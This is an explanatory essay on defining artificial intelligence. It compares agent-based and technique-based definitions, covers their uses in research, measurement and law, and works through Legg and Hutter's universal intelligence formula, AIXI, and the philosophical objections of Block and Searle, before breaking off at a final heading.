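# How to define artificial intelligence: by what a system achieves or by how it is built

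## What a definition of artificial intelligence is asked to do

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the ability of machines to do things that people associate with intelligence, such as learning, reasoning and using language. The term is also the name of the branch of computer science that tries to give machines that ability. It is some seventy years old, but the people who use it still do not agree on a definition. Most proposed definitions are either agent-based or technique-based. An agent-based definition depends on how well a system pursues goals by interacting with an environment, regardless of its inner workings. A technique-based definition lists methods, such as logical inference and neural networks, and includes any system that uses them. Others think the search for a definition is misguided because the term does not refer to a single thing.

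### One name for three things

Some of the disagreement arises because people are defining different things. "AI" can mean a property, the intelligence that machines have to varying degrees. Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to capture this property in *Universal Intelligence* with a formula meant to apply to any machine. "AI" can also mean a research field, or the class of software products that companies sell under that label.

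A theory of intelligence does not necessarily set the boundaries of AI as a research field. Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that intelligence is "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, objected that Wang had promised to set the boundaries of a research area but had instead given a theory of intelligence in general. The objection seems fair, because someone could accept Wang's theory and still not know whether a paper on route planning belongs at an AI conference.

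The Carnegie Endowment (2022), a think tank, notes that companies market some simple technologies as AI that their own engineers would call "classic statistical methods". Published definitions also differ in what they describe. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, observes that some describe a discipline ("the science of", "the study of") and others a system. A law needs the second kind, because it cannot impose requirements such as record-keeping on a discipline.

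### The Dartmouth proposal and two kinds of method

The phrase "artificial intelligence" goes back to *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 31 August 1955). It proposed that ten men work for two months at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. The project rested on the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The proposers wanted machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves.

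Under that one aim they listed seven topics, whose methods have little in common. In the entry on language, they speculated that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules of reasoning. In the next, they asked how to arrange a set of hypothetical neurons so that they form concepts. Later entries cover a theory of how complex a calculation is and the idea that creative thinking differs from merely competent thinking by an injection of randomness. The proposal therefore supports both kinds of definition, since its conjecture states a goal and much of its list consists of approaches. John McCarthy, one of the four proposers, later wrote a short recollection, *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), about how far the summer was the beginning of AI. He began it by remarking that thoughts about thinking machines were old. Some critics say the new name was marketing from the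 start.

The rules of reasoning and the neurons stand for what researchers now call symbolic and sub-symbolic methods. Symbolic methods manipulate explicit rules, facts or search trees. For example, a programmer might write a rule that moves a message to the junk folder if the sender is unknown and the message asks for a bank transfer. Anyone can read the rule and see why a message was moved, but the filter will miss any fraud the programmer did not foresee.

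Sub-symbolic methods store what they have learned as numbers, without explicit rules. For the same job, the programmer sets up a neural network, a web of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, and writes no rule about bank transfers. The programmer then runs the network on many thousands of messages that people have already marked as junk or not. After each batch, a training procedure adjusts the strengths to reduce errors. The result is a long table of numbers that sorts mail, perhaps very well, though no single number has to stand for "asks for a bank transfer". Many working systems combine symbolic and sub-symbolic methods, for instance by using a network to score the positions that a search program explores.

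### How researchers and policy documents define AI

The best-known way of sorting the definitions comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whose *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* is the field's standard textbook. They compared the definitions in eight earlier textbooks, published between 1978 and 1993, and found that they differed on whether the standard is human or ideal (that is, rational) and whether it applies to thinking or to acting. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2019) illustrates each of the four combinations with a published definition.

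| | Acting | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| **Like humans** | Making computers do what takes intelligence when humans do it (Alan Turing Institute) | Machines imitating the processes of human intelligence (Deutsche Telekom) |
| **Rationally** | Systems that analyse their environment and act, with some autonomy, to reach specific goals (European Commission) | Computer programming that learns and adapts (Google) |

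Alan Turing's test sets a standard for acting like a human. A machine passes if an interrogator cannot tell its written answers from a person's. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon set a standard for thinking like a human. They compared the order and timing of their General Problem Solver's steps with those of people working on the same problems. Formal logic provides the standard for thinking rationally. A system acts rationally if it does whatever leads to the best expected outcome, and agent-based definitions use this standard.

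Technique-based definitions have no obvious place in the table, which groups them by aim rather than method. Google's entry fits awkwardly because "learns and adapts" describes a way of building programs at least as much as an ideal of thought.

Krafft and colleagues used the scheme to examine whether researchers and policy documents use the term AI in the same way. They surveyed two groups of AI researchers in May and July 2019. The 98 researchers in the first group rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that each of six technologies was based on AI. For Siri, Apple's voice assistant, 93% agreed, compared with 80% for automated licence plate readers and 74% for software that compares police booking photographs. Only 11% agreed for an infrared camera, and nobody did for binoculars. They were divided over the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, with 60% agreeing that it was based on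 AI.

Only 18 of the 98 respondents wrote a definition when asked for one. The two coders classified 72% of these definitions as setting an ideal standard rather than a human one, but they had at first agreed on just 56% of the answers, so the 72% figure is weak evidence by itself. The second survey gives better support. In it, 86 researchers chose among ready-made options, and 65% preferred an example definition that set an ideal standard.

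Krafft and colleagues examined 40 English-language documents on AI ethics and policy from 2017 to 2019. Fifteen made recommendations about AI without defining it. Of the definitions in the others, 57% compared machines with human thought or behaviour. By a cruder measure, the word "human" appeared in 62% of the policy definitions and 28% of the researchers'. Krafft and colleagues worried that people who picture AI as humanlike will write rules for future machines and overlook technology already in use, such as licence plate readers.

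That finding describes the situation in 2019 and rests on a small set of documents, many of them from companies and campaign groups rather than legislators. The law has changed since. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and traces most of their definitions to two sources, Russell and Norvig's textbook and the work of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Krafft's group had recommended the OECD's wording, which makes no comparison with humans. The gap has probably narrowed, at least in legal texts.

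No later survey repeats the comparison, but in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) asked 303 researchers a related question between November 2024 and January 2025. They asked about the property of "intelligence" and offered ten criteria. Generalization was chosen by 86%, adaptability and reasoning by 83% each, and goal achievement, the core of agent-based definitions, by 55%. However, the survey defined goal achievement as "accomplishing defined objectives and optimizing for specific tasks", which is much narrower than succeeding at many goals in many settings, so someone who holds an agent-based view might well have chosen adaptability instead.

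Only 29% of respondents to the survey by Højer and colleagues agreed that the language models of that time were intelligent. Students agreed far more often (56%) than senior researchers (about 23%). The survey also confirms that researchers distinguish the field of AI from the property of intelligence. Just 16.2% of respondents gave creating intelligent technology as a research goal, and those who named "AI" as their area were among the most sceptical, with about 73% denying that current systems were intelligent. The survey recruited through mailing lists and social media and reached mostly Western academics, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the broad pattern.

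### Research, measurement and law

LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* starts from people's reasons for defining AI (to build it, to study its effects on society, or to regulate it) rather than looking for the best definition.

Builders of AI use a definition to decide what would count as progress, and Wang argues that the definition also influences the path their research takes. Wang's four criteria for a good definition are closeness to common usage, a sharp boundary, simplicity, and whether it leads to fruitful research. Statutory definitions have no counterpart to the last criterion. A research programme can also continue for decades without a sharp boundary, as AI research has.

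Anyone who wants to count AI needs a definition to decide what to include. *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking* (Murdick, Dunham and Melot, 2020) compared three ways of identifying AI papers in the scientific literature since 2010. A keyword search found 1.08 million papers, a hybrid method from the publisher Elsevier found 1.42 million, and a language model trained on the subject labels on researchers' own preprints found 1.73 million. All three agreed on about 504,000, or 18.8% of the total. Conclusions about national rivalry also depended on the method. In the paper's count, China overtook the United States in highly cited AI papers in 2018, whereas the Allen Institute for AI had projected 2025. The definition accounts for only part of that difference, since the two teams also assigned papers to countries differently.

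Business statistics have a similar problem. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that the measured share of firms using AI rose from about 10% to 17% in November 2025, when the US Census Bureau stopped asking firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services" and asked about any business function instead. This change broadened what counted as "use" without changing the meaning of "AI". But the main European survey asks about eight named technologies, including speech recognition and machine learning, while the American one asks a single general question with a few examples. The St. Louis Fed economists suspect that this difference makes the American survey miss a substantial share of what the European one records. A manager whose firm uses speech recognition may not report it when asked about AI in general.

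In a law, the definition of AI determines who has duties. It can be over-inclusive, covering systems outside the law's purpose, or under-inclusive, missing systems within it. Schuett illustrates both problems with a definition of AI as whatever can achieve goals in the world. A safety law using that definition would cover programs that play games, which hardly need regulating. It would also miss a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because such a car does not achieve its goal.

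A definition of artificial intelligence based on what a system achieves can work for research but fail as law. For an engineer, a self-driving car that runs people over is a failure, so the definition is right to exclude it. A safety regulator, however, needs to cover that car more than any other. The definition could be changed to include any system that pursues a goal, however badly. It would then cover the dangerous car, but it would also cover even more game-playing programs, and courts would have to decide what goal a machine is pursuing.

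Schuett also says a legal definition should be precise, understandable, easy to apply and able to survive technical change. LawAI illustrates the last requirement with the US export controls of the 1990s, which defined a "high-performance computer" by a fixed speed. Officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade. Congress used to leave agencies to interpret and update such terms, but according to Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026), the *Loper Bright* decision of 2024 significantly weakened that authority, so more now depends on how a statute is worded when it is passed.

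### Five systems to try the definitions on

Definitions that sound alike can still classify the same machine differently. Five machines of familiar types will serve as test cases.

The simplest example is a thermostat. Set to 20 °C, it turns the heating on when its sensor reads 19.5 and off when it reads 20.5. The gap keeps the heating from switching on and off rapidly. An engineer chose the rule, and it never changes.

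The chess program uses minimax search. It generates every legal move from the current position, every reply to each, and so on down to a fixed depth. It scores the positions at the bottom with a formula that its programmers wrote, which adds up the pieces and a few other features. Then it works back up. The value V of a position p is

- the formula's score, if p lies at the depth limit;
- the highest V among the positions one move on, if it is the program's turn;
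- the lowest V among them, if it is the opponent's.

Suppose move A allows replies worth +3 and −5 to the program, and move B allows replies worth +1 and 0. The program plays B because B's worst outcome is 0, compared with −5 for A. It has learned nothing from past games and relies only on the rules of chess, the formula and the computer's speed.

The medical expert system is modeled on MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s to advise on bacterial infections. They interviewed specialists and turned their knowledge into several hundred if-then rules. One rule might be that if the bacterium came from the blood and probably entered through the gut, there is fairly strong evidence (0.7 on a scale up to 1) that it belongs to a certain group. To check a possible diagnosis, the program finds the rules that would support it and asks the doctor for any missing facts. It can list the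 rules behind its advice, and it gains new knowledge only when somebody writes another rule.

A bank uses the credit scorecard to decide on loans. A statistician took the records of past borrowers and fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula that relates a person's characteristics to the chance p that they repay:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a fact about the applicant, such as the number of missed payments. The statistician fitted the weights b to match as closely as possible what past borrowers did, then turned them into round points. No missed payments might earn 40 points, five years in the same job 25, and a long-standing bank account 30. An applicant with all three scores 95, which is above a cut-off of 80. The statistician decided which facts to consider, the data determined how many points each one earns, and the points stay fixed while the card is in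 use.

The last system is a chatbot that runs on a large language model, a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers trained the network on a vast body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word, and then trained it further on examples and ratings of good answers. To reply, it predicts one word or fragment, adds it to the conversation, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Sun and colleagues distinguish the model, which is the trained numbers and the architecture that arranges them, from the system, which is the model together with other components such as the interface people use. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data in its training material, and the service returned after its maker, OpenAI, added disclosures. Those changes applied to the system, but the data may have remained embedded in the model.

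## Intelligence as achieving goals in many environments: Legg and Hutter's definition

The most exact agent-based definition comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who developed it between 2005 and 2007 at IDSIA, an AI research institute in Switzerland. They wanted a measure of intelligence that would work for people, dogs, flies, robots, chatbots and expert systems, and they found the existing tests unsuitable. An IQ score compares a person with other people, which makes little sense for machines that can differ by many orders of magnitude. Tests also go out of date. Remembering digits and doing sums once counted as signs of intelligence, but computers now do both easily. Legg and Hutter also agreed with critics who call the Turing test a test of humanness, since a machine may have to fake typing errors and slow arithmetic to pass.

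### What the expert definitions share

Legg and Hutter (2007) began by collecting other people's definitions. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* lists some 70 from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. The psychologist W. F. Dearborn called intelligence "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience". David Wechsler, who designed widely used IQ tests, defined it as the ability to act purposefully, think rationally and deal effectively with the environment. Robert Sternberg called it skill in achieving whatever you want in life, within your own culture. Among AI researchers, Marvin Minsky proposed "the ability to solve hard problems" and John McCarthy "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world".

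Three features kept recurring. Intelligence belongs to an individual that interacts with an environment, and it involves success at a goal. Because so many experts stress learning and adaptation, it must also involve situations the individual could not fully anticipate, so one familiar environment is not enough. Legg and Hutter combined these features: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They had published nearly the same wording two years earlier, in *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (2005).

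Many definitions instead list abilities. A statement signed by 52 experts names several, including reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly and learning quickly. Legg and Hutter answer that intelligence is the effect of these abilities. Their definition already covers the abilities, because an agent without them would fail in many environments. It also allows for machines that succeed through abilities humans do not have.

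The agreement among experts is a little less impressive than it looks. Legg and Hutter based their definition on ten others that they had picked because they saw a similar perspective in them, and other entries in their collection mention neither goals nor environments. Lewis Terman, who adapted the first modern intelligence test for Americans, defined intelligence as "the ability to carry on abstract thinking". Legg and Hutter object that this only moves the problem to defining abstract thinking. That seems right, but it doesn't show that Terman shared their view. They also accept that no definition is objectively the correct one.

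Legg and Hutter's better argument, in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), is that even people who would define intelligence differently must want machines with a general and flexible capacity to succeed if they want machines to be powerful and useful. The idea also appeals to people who study decisions rather than minds. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which deals with choices made on incomplete data, favors linking intelligence to good decisions across many environments.

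### The agent, the environment and the reward

To turn the sentence into mathematics, Legg and Hutter borrowed the framework of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends a perception, which has two parts, an observation o and a reward r between 0 and 1. The agent replies with an action a. In one of their examples the possible perceptions are (cold, 0.0), (warm, 1.0) and (hot, 0.3), so this environment pays best for warmth. The exchange builds up a history:

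o₁ r₁ a₁ o₂ r₂ a₂ o₃ r₃ a₃ …

The agent, written π, is a rule that takes the history so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. For instance, π(a₂ | o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂) is the probability that the agent takes action a₂ after the history o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂. The rule can be anything, including a neural network, a program that prints the digits of a fixed number regardless of the history, or a person pressing buttons. The environment, written μ, is also a rule, which takes the history and gives a probability for each possible next perception.

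The agent learns its goal through the reward, a number the environment sends to indicate how well things are going, much as a trainer gives a dog treats. If designers built the goal in, each agent would have only one, and explaining the goal in words would not work for agents that don't understand language, such as dogs. In a narrow sense every agent has the same goal, to collect reward, but in a broader sense the goal can be winning a game or solving a puzzle, depending on what the environment rewards. Anyone who wants to set an agent a new task therefore only has to specify a new environment.

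This generality makes a low score hard to interpret, because the agent may have been unable to do the task or may never have worked out what the task was. Psychologists who test animals know this problem well.

Legg and Hutter illustrate the framework with the Two Coins Game. In each round, somebody tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. The player wins both coins if the guess is correct and nothing otherwise. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the coins on the table are the observation, and the reward is $1 or $0. With fair coins, μ is as follows.

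| Guess | Chance of winning | Average winnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 heads | 1/4 | $0.25 |
| 1 head | 1/2 | $0.50 |
| 2 heads | 1/4 | $0.25 |

The best agent for this environment is very simple. It guesses 1 with probability 1 after every history.

Now suppose the coins are biased and each lands heads with probability q. Two heads come up with probability q² and exactly one head with probability 2q(1 − q), so 2 becomes the better guess once q is above 2/3. If q is 0.8, guessing 2 wins 64% of the time and guessing 1 wins only 32%. An agent that always guesses 1 will then win half as often as it could. An agent that counts heads for a while and then picks the better guess will do well with either pair of coins, though it may win a little less often in the early rounds. Legg and Hutter want to measure this second kind of success, in which the agent has to figure out its environment.

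### How to total the reward

"Collect as much reward as possible" is still ambiguous, because reward can come early or late. For example, a hasty agent might quickly find a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle and stick to it. A patient agent might spend 80 cycles exploring, earning an average of 0.2 per cycle, and then earn 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles, the hasty agent has 90 and the patient one has 36. Their totals are equal at cycle 640, and the patient agent stays ahead after that.

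Researchers usually settle such cases by discounting, which multiplies a reward i steps ahead by γⁱ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 ten steps ahead and about 0.004 a hundred steps ahead, so in practice the agent plans only about 20 steps ahead. But choosing γ means deciding how far ahead an intelligent agent should look, and for any choice there is some task that needs a longer view. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. Legg and Hutter wanted one definition of intelligence, and discounting would have given them a different one for each γ.

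Their solution was to admit only environments whose total reward, over the whole of time, can never exceed 1. The value of agent π in environment μ is then just the expected sum:

V(π, μ) = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …] ≤ 1

The E stands for the expected value, an average over all the ways the interaction might go, weighted by probability. The cap keeps the sum finite and puts every environment on the same scale. Each environment's rewards now also determine how much early success counts relative to late success, and the agent has to discover this along with everything else.

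The Two Coins Game as it stands can exceed the cap, because it can pay a dollar a round forever. Shrinking the prize each round fixes this. If a correct guess pays 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, the total can never exceed 1. With fair coins, the agent that always guesses 1 then has V = 1/2, and an agent that guesses at random has V = 1/3.

Capping the total reward seems natural in a game but odd in the real world, where there is no reason for a limit. Legg and Hutter reply that a reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, like the pain of touching something hot, and not something the universe itself supplies. Strictly, they say, a third component between the agent and the environment should turn states of the world into rewards, and the cap would apply to that component. They made it part of the environment for simplicity. They could not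 make it part of the agent, because an agent that controlled its own reward would give itself the maximum forever.

### Which environments count, and for how much

Legg and Hutter limit the "wide range of environments" in their informal definition to computable environments, meaning those whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. The widest range would include every possible μ, but most of these have no finite description, so no computer could run them as tests, and most would contain little structure for an agent to learn.

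This restriction still leaves infinitely many environments, with no limit on how complicated they can be. It also allows random environments, because only the probabilities have to be computable. No program can predict a particular run of coin tosses, but a very short one can assign each toss a 50% chance of heads. As far as anyone knows, no physical process violates the restriction, including quantum processes and chaotic ones like the weather. If someone discovered one that did, Legg and Hutter would expect to rebuild the definition on a richer model of computation.

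Infinitely many environments can't all have the same positive weight if the weights are to add up to a finite total, so Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments. They justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, nearly everyone says that 10 follows 2, 4, 6, 8. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. People who set intelligence tests mark 10 as correct because they regard a preference for simple patterns as part of intelligence, and an agent in an unfamiliar environment is in the same position as the person taking the test.

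Legg and Hutter give an example of how preferring the simplest explanation can sometimes lead to disaster. A stranger lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" For each of the first twelve notes, a player who says yes gets the note. A sensible player will therefore say yes to the thirteenth, but in this game the stranger shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say no and survive. We would still call the first player more intelligent, so a measure of intelligence has to reward sound choices on average over many environments rather than depend on the outcome in one.

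Legg and Hutter measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object on a chosen reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short program can print zeros in a loop, while a trillion random digits have a high K because no program much shorter than the digits themselves can produce them. Similarly, the K of an environment is the length of its shortest description. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment μ has a weight of 2^(−K(μ)).

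A complex environment need not be difficult. A very intricate environment could give full reward whatever the agent does. Its Kolmogorov complexity, K, would be high, but an agent that never moved would succeed perfectly. Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty because they are applying Occam's razor, which favors simpler hypotheses about the world regardless of how easy it is to succeed in that world.

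### The formula and a toy calculation

Putting the pieces together gives the universal intelligence of an agent, written with the Greek capital upsilon:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π is the agent, the rule from histories to actions that is up for measurement.
- μ is a single environment, and E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
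- V(π, μ) is the reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ over all time, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of μ in bits, so 2^(−K(μ)) is its weight.
- Σ means that one multiplies reward by weight for each environment and adds up the results.

The weights sum to at most 1, so Υ also lies between 0 and 1. Legg and Hutter show that Υ equals the agent's expected reward in a single environment that mixes all the others in proportion to their weights. Υ is therefore roughly how well an agent would do if someone picked its environment at random, with most of the probability on simple ones, and did not tell the agent which one it was in.

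To see how the weights work, suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. A specialist gets the full reward in the 10-bit environment and nothing in the other two. A generalist does moderately well in the 3-bit and 5-bit environments and badly in the 10-bit one.

| Environment | K | Weight 2^(−K) | Specialist's V | Generalist's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
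| B | 5 | 0.03125 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 10 | 0.00098 | 1 | 0.1 |
| **Υ** | | | **about 0.001** | **about 0.091** |

The generalist's total is 0.075 + 0.0156 + 0.0001, or about 93 times the specialist's. Becoming perfect at C would raise the generalist's score by only about 1%, while the specialist could more than double its score by earning just 0.01 in A.

We cannot calculate actual values of Υ, because K is incomputable and depends somewhat on the reference machine. But we can often work out which of two agents must score higher.

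### From a random agent to AIXI

Legg and Hutter checked the formula by ranking some simple agents and asking whether the order made sense. An agent that acts at random ranks near the bottom, and only an agent trying to fail would reliably do worse. The random agent receives some reward because some environments give reward whatever the agent does, but it never exploits a pattern.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, also has a very low score. Its V is very high in the environment that represents chess, but chess takes many bits to describe. If the shortest description were only 300 bits long, chess would have a weight of about 5 × 10⁻⁹¹, and even perfect play could not add more than that to the total. Deep Blue earns little reward in other environments because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter remark that if the rules of the game changed,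 Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers had reworked it. They do not say whether Deep Blue ranks above or below the random agent.

Legg and Hutter rank a simple learning program above both. It keeps a table of the average reward that followed each pair of observation and action. When it sees an observation again, it takes the action with the best record 90% of the time and a random action the other 10%, in case another action is better. The program would always lose to Deep Blue at chess. It ranks higher because it learns basic regularities that Deep Blue misses in a huge number of environments, including the very simple ones that carry most of the weight in the definition.

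More memory should raise the score further. For example, an environment might reward the agent only when its action differs from its previous one. The best policy is then to alternate between up and down. The table learner cannot discover this because it keeps no record of its last action, but an agent whose table covers the last two cycles can.

Foresight should also help. In another environment, the agent is at the bottom of a playground slide, where it can rest for a small reward or climb for none. After climbing, it slides down in the next cycle and receives 16 times the reward for resting in that cycle. Resting for the first two cycles earns a total of 3/64, while climbing and then sliding earns 16/64. An agent that considers only the next reward will rest, except when one of its random actions sends it up the ladder, whereas an agent that adds up its estimates of the next two rewards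 will climb.

These comparisons are plausible arguments rather than proofs. For example, a longer table takes more cycles to fill, so the agent with less memory might score higher in an environment that gives most of its reward at the start. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that it is usually hard to establish which of two more complex agents ranks higher. They decline to rank humans. People would spot the patterns in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses, and Legg and Hutter wonder whether some learning algorithms might do as well across the full range of environments.

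AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter proposed in 2000, is at the top, according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026). AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and gives simpler environments higher probability, in the same proportions as Υ. After each perception it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, so hypotheses that predicted the perception become more probable and the others less. Then it considers every possible course of future actions and responses, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. It needs no separate instruction to explore, because the expected reward of trying something new already includes any later reward that the resulting information is likely to bring. It stops exploring once it is sure enough of its surroundings.

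No agent can have a higher Υ than AIXI. This is unsurprising, because Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had built to match AIXI's equations. A specialist may well earn more reward than AIXI in any one environment, but AIXI's advantage is in the weighted average across environments. Hutter also proved, independently of the ranking, that AIXI's performance approaches the best possible in every environment where a general agent can manage that at all, so a score near the top does go with great power. But AIXI, like Υ, is incomputable, so programmers can only build approximations of it.

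Legg and Hutter still use the measure. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report they co-wrote on what might follow human-level AI, calls Υ the "Legg-Hutter score" and uses it to formalize what it means for one machine to be more intelligent than another. A list of AI techniques drawn up in 2007 would have needed several revisions since then, but the formula, which dates from the same year, did not have to change to cover large language models, which did not yet exist.

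### Why the inner workings do not count

Υ depends only on what an agent does after each history, so two agents that always act alike have the same score, whatever happens inside them. Some philosophers think this is the flaw in such definitions.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block described a hypothetical machine that stores a list of conversations. A large team of programmers writes down every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's remarks are all sensible. To keep the personality consistent, they might give the answers that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each further reply from the judge, it picks again from the conversations that match so far. The machine can answer anything sensibly for an hour, but Block wrote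 that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of everything it says, including any clever puns.

Block compares the machine to a man named Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, with black against one and white against the other, and relays each one's moves to the other. Jones seems to play brilliantly, but his play is no evidence of his own skill because the grandmasters choose all the moves. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

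One objection is that nobody could build such a machine, since one estimate that Block considers puts the number of conversations at 10^1500, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible to refute the definition, because a definition is supposed to specify what intelligence is.

A machine that looks up its actions in a table can also come as close as one likes to the Υ of any agent, however clever. An agent has only a finite number of possible actions and perceptions, so there are only finitely many histories of any given length. A finite table can therefore list what the clever agent would do after every history of up to n cycles, and a machine that follows the table will earn exactly what the agent earns over those cycles. Total reward never exceeds 1, so the amount left to earn after cycle n, and with it the possible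 gap in Υ, shrinks towards zero as n grows.

John Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, raised a slightly different objection. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules for which Chinese symbols to hand back in response to which others. He identifies the symbols purely by shape. People outside pass in stories and questions, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still does not understand a word of Chinese. He argues that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it does not understand Chinese either. A popular reply is that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese even though the man does not. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and apply them in his head. He would then be the whole system, but still would not understand Chinese.

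Legg and Hutter concede that their measure is open to both challenges, but they do not see this as a problem. An agent with a very high Υ can, by definition, succeed in a vast range of environments, even if it does so very inefficiently by using an enormous table. They treat understanding, consciousness and creativity the same way. Υ already partly measures any of these traits that affects performance in some environment, and a trait that never affects performance has no bearing on what Legg and Hutter set out to build.

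Whether this reply is adequate depends largely on what "intelligent" means. Block says he uses the word to mean having thought or reason at all, not the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another. Legg and Hutter measure degrees of ability, so one can consistently hold that the giant table has enormous ability and no thoughts. The reply is adequate for an engineer, or anyone worried about what a machine might be able to do, since ability seems to be what they should measure. But Υ doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the machine has a mind.

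Some philosophers also dispute Block's example. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. If that is right, a definition based on behaviour need not count the machine as intelligent. But the machine's behaviour would then have to differ somewhere from an intelligent person's, and Block designed the machine so that its behaviour would not differ within the hour.

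Even for people who accept the reply, examining a machine's inner workings can provide useful evidence. Nobody can test a machine in every environment, and Legg and Hutter warn about machines that take human IQ tests. Such a machine might score respectably using special routines, one for number sequences and another for verbal analogies, while being nearly useless at anything else. Its code would probably reveal this even if its answers alone did not.

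### The five test systems on one scale

The thermostat has a score, since any rule from histories to actions counts as an agent. Its Υ is very low because its actions don't depend on reward. It would do well in an environment that rewards warmth, but in one that rewards cold rooms it would go on heating them, and even the table learner would soon do better.

The chess program's Υ is also low, for the same reasons as Deep Blue's. If its engineers let it search ten moves deeper, its Υ would hardly change, because the improvement affects only one environment, which has a very small weight.

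The medical expert system is a more awkward case because its advice draws on real expertise. But it works in only one environment, which involves bacteria, patients and doctors and so must have a very high K, and it doesn't learn from whether patients recover. Legg and Hutter discuss an old definition of intelligence as "the capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed", and ask whether a library would then be intelligent. In their view, knowledge counts only if the agent can use it effectively. The expert system can use its several hundred rules for only one purpose, so its score stays very low however good its advice is.

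How well the credit scorecard does under this definition depends on what counts as the agent. The printed card is a fixed rule that turns facts about an applicant into a yes or a no, and it scores about as badly as the thermostat. The procedure that produced the card is a different agent. If the bank reran the regression after every repayment or default and used the new weights for the next applicant, this agent would adapt, and it could learn simple patterns in many environments unrelated to loans. But it would have to approve some applicants it would otherwise reject, because a bank never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

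The same choice arises with the chatbot. Genewein and colleagues note that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with a language model's design and training procedure together, not with the finished model. To compare AIXI with the finished model, one should first give AIXI the same training data. The language model might still do better on a particular set of tests because it is more specialised, but AIXI must eventually do better as the tests become broader.

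Even with its numbers fixed, the chatbot is far more adaptable than the other four systems, because it replies on the basis of the whole conversation and can use what happened earlier. Given the results of fifty rounds of the Two Coins Game as text, a current model can notice that the coins favour heads and change its guess. It could adapt similarly in a great many simple environments, and simple environments count most. It would do worse in environments that take a very long time to learn. Genewein and colleagues list continual learning, very long inputs and robust planning among the weaknesses of today's models. Nobody has calculated the chatbot's Υ, but it is probably far higher than that of any of the other four.

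This ranks the five systems but doesn't show which of them are AI. Every agent has a Υ, including the random one, and so do people. The formula sets no threshold between ordinary software and AI. Genewein and colleagues find the continuum convenient because they don't have to fix exact thresholds. When they name levels, they describe them by comparison with people. Artificial general intelligence is a system at the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is one that outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human, does not qualify as superintelligent because it is superhuman in only one domain. A bank that asked whether its scorecard was AI would learn only that the card's Υ is tiny, and would still have to choose a threshold itself.

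## Objections to universal intelligence and the alternatives they produced

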